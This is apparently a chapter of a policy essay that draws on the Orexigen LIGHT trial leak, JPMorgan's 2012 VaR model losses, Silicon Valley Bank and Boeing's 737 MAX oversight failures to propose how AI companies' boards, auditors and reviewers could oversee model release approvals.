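### Orexigen and the LIGHT trial

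The rule that only the board sees the closed report also has a practical purpose, which became clear when Orexigen Therapeutics broke it. The company made Contrave, an obesity drug that regulators feared might cause heart attacks and strokes. Its LIGHT trial tested this by comparing Contrave with a placebo. The first analysis, after a quarter of the planned events (mainly heart attacks and strokes), had to rule out a doubling of the risk, and the completed trial was meant to rule out a 40% increase.

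The first analysis contained 94 events, 59 on the placebo and 35 on Contrave, according to NEJM's blog (2015). That is a 41% reduction. The figures helped Contrave win approval in September 2014, according to AJMC's *From Contrave Saga, Renewed Faith in Trials Built on Trust*. Orexigen was supposed to keep them strictly confidential, but it shared them with more than 100 people inside and outside the company. When the FDA found out, it told Orexigen it would have to run a second trial.

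The figures became public in March 2015 because Orexigen had used them to support a patent and then reported them in a securities filing. Its shares rose 32%, according to BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015). Steve Nissen, the Cleveland Clinic cardiologist who led the trial, said that the release was "strictly forbidden" and that neither the monitoring board nor the trial's executive committee had approved it.

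The reduction did not last. By May the trial had reached half of its planned events, with 102 on placebo and 90 on Contrave, a difference of about 12% that was not statistically significant. BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015) reports that the trial would end early and that Orexigen's shares fell 14%.

| Period | Events on placebo | Events on Contrave | Difference on Contrave |
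|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the first analysis | 59 | 35 | 41% fewer |
| Between the two analyses | 43 | 55 | 28% more |
| Total at the second analysis | 102 | 90 | 12% fewer |

The middle row is the second count minus the first. A split of 55 to 43 could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that Contrave became dangerous. But anyone who bought the shares or took the drug because of the first row relied on a number that the next 98 events did not support.

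LIGHT's first result would not have crossed an O'Brien-Fleming stopping boundary for benefit. If the two groups were the same size, a split of 59 to 35 gives a *Z* of about 2.5. That passes the ordinary significance threshold of 1.96, but a quarter of the way through a trial the O'Brien-Fleming boundary would be about 4. The analysis was meant to test whether Contrave doubled the risk, and it was good evidence on that question, but it was poor evidence that the drug protected the heart.

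Knowledge of the number damaged the trial because a patient who believes the drug prevents heart attacks has a reason to leave a trial that may have given them a placebo, and a doctor has a reason not to enrol new patients. The executive committee agreed unanimously that the release had made it impossible to complete LIGHT as planned. According to Cleveland Clinic (2016), the committee published the later figures so that patients and doctors would not use the drug believing it helped the heart. In an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Research improprieties, misleading claims*, Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty accused Orexigen of ignoring the monitoring board and defying the FDA. The replacement trial was under way by March 2016, so the question LIGHT was meant to settle was still open a year after the leak.

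Orexigen legitimately needed some interim data for its application to the FDA. AJMC argues that the trial would probably have run its course if the company had restricted the data to a few employees whose only job was to put them into the application. Similarly, the FDA's 2006 guidance already recommended that a sponsor with a compelling need for interim results send the board written questions, preferably ones with yes-or-no answers, and keep the employees who see the answers away from the running of the trial. Orexigen could have asked whether the analysis ruled out a doubling of the risk, although the FDA would have wanted the figures as well.

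### A competent reader for the board

The objection that directors would struggle to interpret raw records also applies to monitoring boards, because a trial with thousands of patients produces far more data than a few part-time members can read.

Monitoring boards read summaries of the trial data rather than all of it. The FDA's draft recommends that they not routinely review every side effect individually. The independent statistician, not the sponsor, turns the data into tables. The board's members have the expertise to interpret these tables, and they can ask for further analyses and examine the underlying data.

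The sponsor can still contribute its knowledge of the trial by helping to design the tables before there are any results. Its staff can argue for the measurements they consider important, but they can't drop one because it turned out badly. An AI company's managers and board could likewise agree on a template for approval records, with space for dissents and failed tests, before anyone tests the next model.

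It is hard to find the right statistician to report to the board. The person who designed the trial understands it best, and according to the 2006 guidance, letting that person report to the board has mostly worked well. But if the sponsor wants to change the trial partway through, a statistician who has seen the closed data knows which change would favour the drug, and colleagues may infer a good deal from a silence or a facial expression. An outside statistician avoids this problem but needs time to learn the details, and may also feel some pressure because the sponsor is paying them.

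An AI company's board could hire a technical reader on similar terms. The reader would need enough time with the review staff to understand the tests. The directors, not the executive who approves releases, should control the reader's pay and reappointment. This would cost money and slow some releases. The FDA advises sponsors to use monitoring boards only where the risks justify the extra work, and an AI company could likewise reserve the full reading for its most capable models.

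### Differences from an AI release

AstraZeneca and the trial's monitoring board agreed about what to count, even though they disagreed about a number. The trial had one main outcome, symptomatic Covid-19, with a definition written in advance. An AI release has no such single outcome. Reviewers consider biological weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers, and they mostly measure what a model can do, not how much harm it will cause. A technical reader could quickly tell directors that a summary had left out a failed test, but competent people who had read everything might still disagree about whether the failure should have blocked the release.

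Trials also follow a fixed protocol, while AI testing changes from one model to the next. Testers invent new attacks, engineers alter the safeguards in response, and the released version may differ from the one tested first. Stopping boundaries from medicine therefore don't transfer directly, but the problem of repeated looks does arise when a company repeats a test until the model passes. If a weak safeguard has a 20% chance of surviving any one round of attacks, and the company runs five independent rounds and reports the best, it has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of reporting a pass. An overseer who saw only that pass would be badly misled, but could avoid this by seeing all five rounds and a rule, written beforehand, for how many the safeguard must survive.

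The comparison group is the hardest part of a clinical trial to reproduce. The monitoring board in the diabetes example can tell whether the drug causes heart attacks because it can compare patients who took it with similar patients who did not. If cyberattacks increase after an AI release, nobody can observe what would have happened without the release. The attackers may have used another company's model, or no model at all. A developer can run a controlled study of a narrow question, such as how much further beginners get on a laboratory task with the model's help, but it can't randomise the general release of a model that everyone can use.

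Confidentiality also serves a different purpose at an AI company. A drug sponsor stays blind so that it cannot bias the trial, and the need for secrecy mostly ends with the trial. An AI company's managers have already seen the test results when they approve a release, so hiding the results from them would achieve nothing. The company's concern is that outsiders might learn its trade secrets or how to defeat its safeguards, which is also why Anthropic and OpenAI can redact some of what outside evaluators publish. A leak could still spoil future tests if the questions ended up in a model's training data. But directors who read the record of a finished review do not disturb it the way Orexigen disturbed LIGHT, and rereading it does not raise the false-alarm rate of completed tests.

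## Banking: independent model review and the JPMorgan losses of 2012

In banking, a model is a method of calculation that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the amount that a set of trades could lose in a day. Banks use these estimates to decide how to lend, trade and set aside capital, so US regulators expect someone other than a model's builder to check the model. The reviewers are usually bank employees, like the review staff at an AI company and unlike a drug trial's monitoring board, which comes from outside the company. Reviewers may have to criticise colleagues who are more senior and bring in more money.

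The fullest US guidance on independent model review is the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers use "SR 11-7" for both the guidance and the Federal Reserve letter that came with it, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), after the letter's number. Regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, but it applied during the JPMorgan case and, unlike its successor, covers reports to the board.

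### Model review under SR 11-7

Under SR 11-7, a bank assigns someone to keep an inventory of all its models that are in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry gives the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for building and validating it, the dates of past and planned validations, and any exceptions to policy. A variant that needs its own validation gets its own entry. An AI company that followed this last rule would be less likely to mistake the approval of one version for the approval of another.

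Validation means checking that a model works as intended. Validators should be people who neither built nor use the model and who gain nothing if it passes. They examine the theory and data behind it, test how much small changes in the inputs change its output, and compare its forecasts with what later happened (back-testing). The developers can do some of this work, but an independent reviewer has to critically review that work and run further tests. The bank then reviews each model at least once a year.

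The central idea of the Federal Reserve and OCC's guidance is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the traders' profits has poor incentives, and one who can't follow the mathematics lacks competence. Even a competent reviewer with good incentives may achieve nothing if managers can ignore the findings. The regulators also warned banks against relying on a model's users for criticism, because users seldom object to a result that favours them.

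By this standard, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is probably competent, but it has limited influence, since the company's leadership can decide without it.

SR 11-7 allowed conditional approvals. If validators found serious deficiencies, the bank was supposed to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until they were fixed. Control staff could let a business unit use a model temporarily before the usual validation was complete, but they had to set a timeline for finishing the work and limit the model's use in the meantime. If missing data made proper validation impossible, the bank had to disclose this in its reports to users and senior managers.

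The board received less information than the validators did. Its sources were internal audit and regular reports from senior managers on significant model risk and compliance with policy. The guidance called for a clear executive summary in each validation report, including the model's major limitations, but it did not call for sending those reports to directors.

### Why JPMorgan's traders wanted a new model

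JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for measuring risk in its Chief Investment Office less than ten months after regulators issued SR 11-7. The office was supposed to manage the bank's excess cash while minimising risk. Its London traders held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies seem likely to default on their debts. The portfolio began as a hedge, but the trades became so large that the bank could not easily exit them, according to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses*.

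Two long reports reconstruct what happened. JPMorgan's management task force published *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that March. The task force consisted of executives examining their own bank, so its admissions are more credible than its excuses. The subcommittee used internal emails and call recordings, and interviewed both bankers and regulators. The two reports agree on most of the facts about the model.

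The office measured its risk by value-at-risk, or VaR. A one-day VaR of $95 million at the 95% level means that the bank expects to lose more than $95 million on only about one trading day in 20. In January 2012, the VaR limit was $95 million for the office and $125 million for the whole bank. In the middle of that month, the office's trades pushed both the office's VaR and the bank's over their limits.

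The office could have sold some positions, but Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved raising the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of January. According to the request they approved, the office had an improved model nearly ready that would lower its VaR.

Work on that model had begun in 2011. According to the task force, a trader responsible for the portfolio thought the old model exaggerated the risk and asked for a better one. The request had some basis, since risk models can be too cautious, and new international capital rules were giving banks other reasons to revise theirs. But managers had also told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators calculate how much capital a bank must hold, and a lower risk estimate would help it do so. The office therefore stood to gain if the model was approved,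 and it supplied both the model and the person who built it.

### Approval with work left to do

JPMorgan had a separate Model Review Group, as SR 11-7 required. The reviewers found that the office calculated VaR through a chain of Excel spreadsheets, with staff copying and pasting data from one to the next by hand, and recorded that this process was prone to error. They accepted very limited back-testing, partly because the office lacked the data for more. The man who built the model had never developed a VaR model before, and the office gave him little help.

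The group approved the model on 30 January 2012 with an action plan for the office to automate the calculation, which it never finished doing. The task force found that the office's trading side had pressed for a quick decision, and saw some evidence that this pressure made the reviewers hurry and more willing to overlook flaws. The reviewers were competent and formally separate from the traders, so their weakness seems to have been a lack of influence.

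The change immediately halved the reported risk. For the same positions on 27 January, the old model gave the office a VaR of $132 million and the new one gave $66 million, well below the limit.

Part of the reduction may have come from a mistake in arithmetic. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that an error in a spreadsheet formula lowered the VaR. The task force's report explains the error. To estimate volatility, the spreadsheet measured how far a rate had moved from its old value *a* to its new value *b*. The modeller meant to divide the difference by the average of the two:

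(*b* − *a*) / ((*a* + *b*) / 2).

The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

(*b* − *a*) / (*a* + *b*).

The sum is twice the average, so every movement came out half as large as it should have. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the intended formula would give a change of 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 4.8%.

The task force could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet, so the reviewers may never have seen the faulty version. The error does not account for the whole fall in VaR, because the new method differed from the old one in other ways. The bank found the mistake while reviewing the model that spring. It returned to the old model in May and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

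By then the traders had roughly tripled the portfolio, from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion at the end of March. These are notional amounts, the sums the contracts refer to, and far exceed what the bank could plausibly lose. On 23 March, Ina Drew, who ran the office, ordered the traders to stop. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

The model was only partly to blame. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April, but the traders carried on. In early March, another of the bank's measures indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a bad year, almost exactly what it went on to lose. The office's head of market risk dismissed the figure as "garbage". Because of the new model, Dimon and Hogan did not have to decide whether to grant a second extension. If the VaR had stayed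 at $132 million, they might have refused and forced the traders to sell, or they might have granted it.

### The approval file, the directors and the examiners

Three groups could have questioned the approval: the reviewers who wrote the file, the directors on the board's Risk Policy Committee, and the OCC examiners who worked inside the bank.

| Record or overseer | Information available in early 2012 | Information missing |
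|---|---|---|
| Approval file | The method, limited back-tests, the warning about manual spreadsheets and the plan to automate them | The formula error, and the office's use of pricing software that the reviewers had not approved |
| Risk Policy Committee | Management's reports to the board | A warning about the dangers of the portfolio |
| OCC examiners | Routine reports showing breached limits, and notice that a new model would lower VaR | Some of the office's regular reports, and an accurate account of its plans |

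The directors had the least information. According to Financial Advisor, a review committee of the board concluded that managers had not raised the portfolio's risks with the risk committee "as they should have", so the directors had no chance to address them.

A director with direct access to the file could have found the open action plan in minutes. Even a director who had never built a risk model could have asked why the bank was already relying on spreadsheets that its own reviewers called error-prone. When a measure of risk halves overnight and nobody has sold anything, the bank has changed how it measures risk, and a director might reasonably ask to see the old and new measurements side by side for a few months.

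An overseer who relied on the file would have shared the reviewers' mistaken belief that the office was using an approved pricing package from an outside vendor. The reviewers learned only later that it was using a program called West End.

Back-testing after the approval might have caught the problem without anyone reading a formula. Suppose the correct one-day VaR was twice the reported figure, and daily gains and losses followed a normal distribution centred on zero. Losses would then exceed the reported VaR on about one day in five, instead of the expected one in 20. A reviewer who watched for 40 trading days and raised an alarm at the sixth loss above the reported VaR would have about an 86% chance of catching the faulty model, and a 1.4% chance of raising a false alarm about a correct one. With the faulty model, the sixth such loss would come on average about 29 trading days after the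 approval, which is 12 March, 11 days before Drew stopped the trading.

However, this test works only if the daily results are accurate. The subcommittee found that from late January the traders valued their positions more and more favourably, which made their losses look smaller. JPMorgan later cut its reported revenue for the quarter by $660 million because it no longer trusted those values. The reviewers would have needed prices from someone other than the traders. Likewise, an AI company's reviewers need test results that the team building the model cannot adjust.

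### Bank examiners' right to read the records

US bank examiners have far stronger rights than any AI company gives its board. Under the National Bank Act, an OCC examiner can thoroughly examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot decide which files are relevant. It can give examiners confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from others, which removes a common excuse for refusal. Corruptly obstructing an examination is punishable by up to five years in prison.

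Examiners work on site all year at the largest banks. The OCC had about 65 at JPMorgan in 2012. Anthropic has likened its embedded evaluators to these resident examiners, though the evaluators work by agreement and lack the examiners' legal powers.

The examiners still missed the danger. In late January 2012, the office told them it planned to shrink the portfolio, but the traders then enlarged it. The bank stopped sending some of the office's regular reports, and the OCC did not ask for them until April, after newspapers had written about the trades. The examiners did not follow up on repeated breaches of limits shown in the reports they did receive. They also did not question a new model that would sharply reduce the VaR, although the bank had told them about it.

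The subcommittee also described a dispute over the investment bank's daily profit figures. JPMorgan stopped supplying them early in 2012 and later resumed. The OCC's lead examiner said that Dimon had thought the regulator was getting too much information. An examiner is legally entitled to such reports, but must still notice when one is missing and be willing to annoy people they see every day by asking for it.

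On 14 January 2013, JPMorgan Chase disclosed consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC that required it to correct its controls. That September it agreed to pay about $920 million in penalties to US and British regulators. The examiners' powers helped regulators establish what had gone wrong, but only after the bank had lost the money.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses well before it failed on 10 March 2023. The bank, which served technology companies, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March, the day after the bank announced a loss on selling some of those bonds, customers withdrew more than $40 billion.

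Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its internal inquiry and published *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* seven weeks after the bank's collapse. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had criticised how it managed liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals, in late 2021, and its board, risk management and internal audit in May 2022.

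The bank had also repeated part of JPMorgan's mistake. Its own model showed that rising interest rates would push the bank over its risk limits. In April 2022, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits there, which lowered the reported risk without changing the bank's bond holdings.

In the summer of 2022, supervisors started preparing a formal agreement to make the bank fix its problems, and they were still working on it when the bank failed. Barr attributes the delay partly to a change in supervisory policy that had led staff to gather more evidence before acting, and partly to lighter rules for banks of that size. He also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how serious the weaknesses were as the bank grew. But more documents would probably not have helped much, because supervisors already had enough to write 31 findings.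 They needed to decide which of those findings could cause the bank to fail and set dates by which it had to act.

JPMorgan's unfinished automation was a similar problem on a smaller scale. The bank's reviewers had recorded a weakness, but the model stayed in use and nobody fixed it. An AI company could avoid this by giving every condition of approval a deadline, after which the approval lapses unless the reviewers confirm that the work is complete. The reviewers would then not have to persuade an executive to withdraw a product that is already earning money.

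### The 2026 rules

US regulators have since loosened their expectations. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from banks and advances in modelling.

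The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the principle of effective challenge, which now depends on reviewers' expertise, independence, and standing in the organisation, but it is less demanding than the earlier guidance on most other points.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
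| Inventory | Banks should maintain one for the whole firm | Common industry practice |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions, with deadlines and limits | Possible for reasons such as urgent business need, with warnings to the people affected and suitable controls |
| Reports to the board | Regular reports from management, plus audit findings | Not covered |
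| Internal audit | Assesses the whole system of model risk management | Has a similar role, but only where the bank includes it |
| Spreadsheets | Particularly prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic in them does not count as a model |

The exclusion for spreadsheets would probably not have exempted JPMorgan's VaR model, which ran in Excel but applied statistical theory. That the new guidance omits boards could matter more, because it contains no instruction for banks to report model risk to their directors, though they may still do so.

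The guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. Regulators can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it violates the law or engages in an unsafe practice. Examiners also keep their right to the records, but they no longer have a detailed standard for judging them.

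The case for the change is reasonable. A small bank can waste a lot of effort documenting a model that hardly affects its decisions, and the same annual review suits some models badly. The regulators also wrote that good validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on the bank's organisation chart. The JPMorgan case partly supports this, since its reviewers sat in a separate group and still gave way. But a reviewer under pressure from a trading desk can cite a firm rule as a reason to refuse, whereas under the 2026 text the desk can answer that its need is urgent.

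Neither version of the guidance offers ready-made rules for advanced AI. The 2026 version excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of both.

### Internal audit and its use at AI companies

Internal auditors normally report to the board's audit committee, not to the executives whose work they check. Companies often call them the third line of defence. At a bank, the first line is the traders who take risks, and the second is the risk staff who limit those risks, including model validators.

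Under SR 11-7, auditors checked that the model inventory was complete and that validation had happened on time, but did not repeat the validators' work. They also judged whether the validators were objective, skilled and senior enough to report bad news. An auditor who had done some of the validation had to stay out of the assessment. Auditors reported their findings to the board or a body acting for it.

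On 30 March 2012, JPMorgan's auditors rated the Chief Investment Office's controls over valuing credit positions as needing improvement. They also noted that the office was using some models that the Model Review Group had not reviewed. Drew had stopped the trading a week earlier, so even a good audit department can report problems too late. It also can't make executives speak to the board's audit committee. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that senior managers had failed to tell the committee promptly what they knew about the valuation problems.

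Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed bringing this arrangement to AI companies in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, first circulated in 2023. He argues that internal auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also expects some friction and warns that management could capture the auditors. Much also depends, he says, on their ability to spot bad practices. Gomez and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further, addressing release gates, levels of access, and how often auditors should look.

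A release gate is a point that a model cannot pass until a named person signs off. An auditor could check one by picking a recent launch from the company's deployment log, comparing it with the approval record, checking that engineers have met any conditions of the approval, and speaking privately with one of the testers. The auditor would not need to rerun the tests, but would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak test. An auditor who did this at JPMorgan in February 2012 would have found the unfinished automation and could have told the audit committee.

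Some of these records would be dangerous if leaked, so access could come in levels. An auditor can check most approvals from the reports, dissents and dates. Fewer people need the raw results or the deployment systems, and fewer still need details of how to make a weapon or defeat a safeguard. Levels reduce the chance of a leak, but they also make it easier for management to hide things. A sensible rule might let auditors move to a higher level on their own authority, record who looked at what, and send any refusal straight to the board committee.

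How often auditors should visit depends on how quickly a bad approval can do harm. At JPMorgan, 53 days passed between the approval of the model and the end of the trading. If auditors visit once a year on a schedule unrelated to approvals, the chance that a visit falls within a given 53-day period is about 15%. The chance rises to about 58% with quarterly visits and 100% with monthly ones. AI companies release models often enough that an annual audit would not reach many of them until long after launch. A company could audit its most capable models, a sample of the rest, and any change that sharply lowers a measured risk or ends the breach of a limit. The last criterion would have picked out the new models at both JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank.

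Capture is harder to prevent. Auditors work beside the people they check, may want a job in the business later, and learn which findings cause trouble. The directors can control the chief auditor's appointment and pay, as they can a technical reader's. They can also bring in outsiders every few years to repeat some of the auditors' work. These measures don't help if the directors ignore what they hear, or if the internal audit department is deficient, as at Silicon Valley Bank, where it was among the problems supervisors had told the bank to fix.

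## Boeing: safety reports to directors and engineers' access to the regulator

Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety in 2018, whereas JPMorgan's had a risk committee that managers failed to warn about the London trades. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

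Some Boeing employees knew about weaknesses in MCAS well before the crashes. They could have reported them up through management to the board, or to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Boeing engineers had a route to the FAA because they did much of its certification work on its behalf.

### Reports to the board between the crashes

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chairman, told the directors most of what they heard about the Lion Air crash. Shareholders later reconstructed his messages from Boeing's files. He first wrote to the board formally about the crash on 5 November 2018, a week after it happened. The directors first discussed it together on 23 November, the day after Thanksgiving, on an optional call. Muilenburg treated the crash largely as a publicity problem and assured them that the plane was safe. In February 2019 the board decided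 to put off any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished theirs, unless it later saw a need for one.

Management's regular reports to the board covered production and the business, and had no standing section on safety. Boeing had internal safety review groups, but they reported to managers.

Boeing's engineering files contained much that directors could have used. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator. The pilot judged that such a delay could be catastrophic. Even a director without engineering training who had read about that test after the Lion Air crash could have asked why the company expected airline pilots to respond faster.

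### Marchand and the duty to have a reporting system

Boeing, like Anthropic and OpenAI, is a Delaware company, so Delaware law sets its directors' duties. Since the 1996 *Caremark* decision, Delaware directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important compliance problems to them, and to pay attention to those reports. Shareholders who sue over breaches of this duty rarely win, because they must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Even a clumsy or unsuccessful effort usually protects a director.

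Shareholders had a rare success in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a large ice-cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in early 2015. It recalled all its products, temporarily closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. Three people died, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

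Blue Bell's managers received a series of positive listeria tests in the years before the outbreak, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad results. Managers gave the directors some favourable news about food safety but did not pass on the unfavourable reports.

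Blue Bell replied that it had followed government rules, kept sanitation manuals and paid for audits, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court did not think this was enough, because none of it ensured that the directors themselves would hear of a contamination problem. Food safety is critical to a company that sells only ice cream, and shareholders can support a claim of bad faith by showing that a board "has undertaken no efforts to make sure it is informed" of such an issue, as Jones Day quotes the opinion.

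### The 2021 ruling on Boeing

Morgan Zurn, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, applied *Marchand* to Boeing in September 2021. Shareholders were suing the directors on the company's behalf, and Zurn found their case plausible enough to continue, for much the same reasons as in *Marchand*. No board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risk. The full board did not discuss safety regularly. Managers reported on it when they chose to, and the warnings they received did not reach the directors.

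Zurn also had to find some sign that the directors knew they were falling short. David Calhoun, then the lead director, had publicly described a faster board response to the crashes than Boeing's records indicated. From this, she inferred that the directors knew what a responsible board would have done. She also let the shareholders argue that the Lion Air crash was a warning and that the board had ignored it.

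In *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that Zurn had ruled on a "partial record" and said that the full record, including complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks, would support them. The point about Calhoun is fair, since a newspaper quotation can easily lose its context. Boeing settled before trial, so no court heard the directors' full defence.

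The finding about the missing reports rests on better evidence. Before suing, the shareholders had obtained more than 630,000 pages from Boeing, including the board's formal papers. Zurn reasoned that if the directors had received regular safety reports, Boeing would have produced them, because they would have helped its case. Unlike an approval log, which could not have revealed OpenAI's India test, Boeing's board papers were supposed to contain everything that managers had formally sent to the directors. A report's absence from those papers was therefore evidence that managers had not formally sent it.

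### More reports, and a missing record

Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019. The settlement Zurn approved in March 2022 added detailed reporting requirements, a commitment to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and a payment of $237.5 million to the company. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes how much more safety reporting the directors then received.

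| | Autumn 2018 | January 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Independent directors with relevant expertise |
| Safety at full board meetings | No regular place on the agenda | Discussed at every meeting |
| First report of a serious incident | A week after Lion Air | Within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| Who wrote the reports | The chief executive and other managers | Managers, including a chief safety officer |

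On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. The aircraft landed safely, with eight people slightly hurt. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to open the panel and replace defective rivets. When they closed it, they did not put the bolts back, record the removal or carry out a quality inspection.

Nobody had written anything down, so no report to the board could have mentioned the missing bolts. But the rivet repair required workers to open the plug, so Boeing could have identified this aircraft before delivery by checking repairs against removal records, if somebody had thought to connect the two jobs.

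The directors did know of the broader weakness, because managers had told them for two years that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. The 2023 compliance report said that this problem had stayed "steady" since 2021 and that the company's efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. It also described extra training and a search for root causes. A busy director could easily take comfort from these efforts and overlook the lack of improvement. The directors would have done well to ask some inspectors privately whether the training was helping.

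Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. In her view, the reports described general manufacturing risks that managers were trying to reduce, and did not alert the board to lawbreaking or a coming disaster that it had to prevent. Many were also unrelated to the missing bolts. She ruled only on whether the shareholders had plausibly alleged bad faith, and a reporting system can satisfy that standard and still leave directors with too little information.

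The ruling also points to a weakness in the duty when applied to AI. Delaware courts are much more willing to hold directors liable for ignoring violations of the law than for misjudging a business risk, and releasing a dangerous model may break no law. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that the oversight duty could apply to companies whose AI systems modify themselves, and advises those companies' lawyers to present the danger to the board as a safety and compliance matter, not a business risk. But no court has yet held that controlling such systems is critical in the sense of *Marchand*.

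### Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA

Congress has allowed the government to delegate aircraft certification since the 1920s, because the regulator has never had enough engineers to check every part of each design. A 2005 rule change allowed the FAA to delegate to whole companies, and Boeing first received this authority in 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, describes a Boeing unit of more than 1,000 employees, known as unit members, who approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

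If Boeing changes part of the flight controls, the FAA first decides whether to approve the change itself or delegate the approval. If it delegates, Boeing's design engineers prepare the analysis and tests, and a unit member decides whether these meet the regulations. The unit member's signature then counts as the FAA's. The unit member must do this work independently of Boeing, though Boeing still pays their salary.

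The 2009 arrangement also weakened the unit members' link to the regulator. Previously, the FAA had appointed individual engineers at manufacturers and dealt with them directly. Under the new arrangement, Boeing chose and managed the unit members, who dealt with the FAA mostly through a Boeing office.

In 2016, Boeing surveyed its unit members. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to results the House committee later obtained. The results don't prove that anyone signed an unsafe design, but when this many engineers fear reporting pressure, that is a serious problem for a system that depends on their being willing to refuse.

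The House committee also found that, at a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that the FAA might require more certification work and pilot training if they described the MCAS software as a new function. They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a unit member, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed.

In January 2021, to settle a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked. It agreed to pay a penalty of $243.6 million and over $2 billion in compensation. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022. Protecting unit members from pressure would not necessarily have prevented the deception Boeing admitted, but an FAA training specialist who regularly spoke to Boeing's flight-control engineers might have discovered it.

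### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the unit members' position in several ways.

- **Appointment:** Boeing still proposes new unit members, but since January 2022 they have needed the FAA's approval.
- **Interference:** A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer breaks the law by interfering with a unit member's certification work, and the FAA can impose a civil penalty. Interference includes threats and harassment, as well as other duties that conflict with the certification work. Unit members must report it to a designated company office, and the company must investigate and inform the FAA.
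- **Direct contact:** Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid unit members and FAA staff to talk to each other. The FAA must also assign its own advisers to unit members who make findings on its behalf.

Engineers' right to contact the FAA directly is probably the most useful of these changes for AI companies to copy. Under the reporting rule, a complaint about interference goes first to an office within the accused company. An engineer who can call the FAA does not have to trust that office. AI testers have no comparable official role, although some new laws protect employees who report serious dangers.

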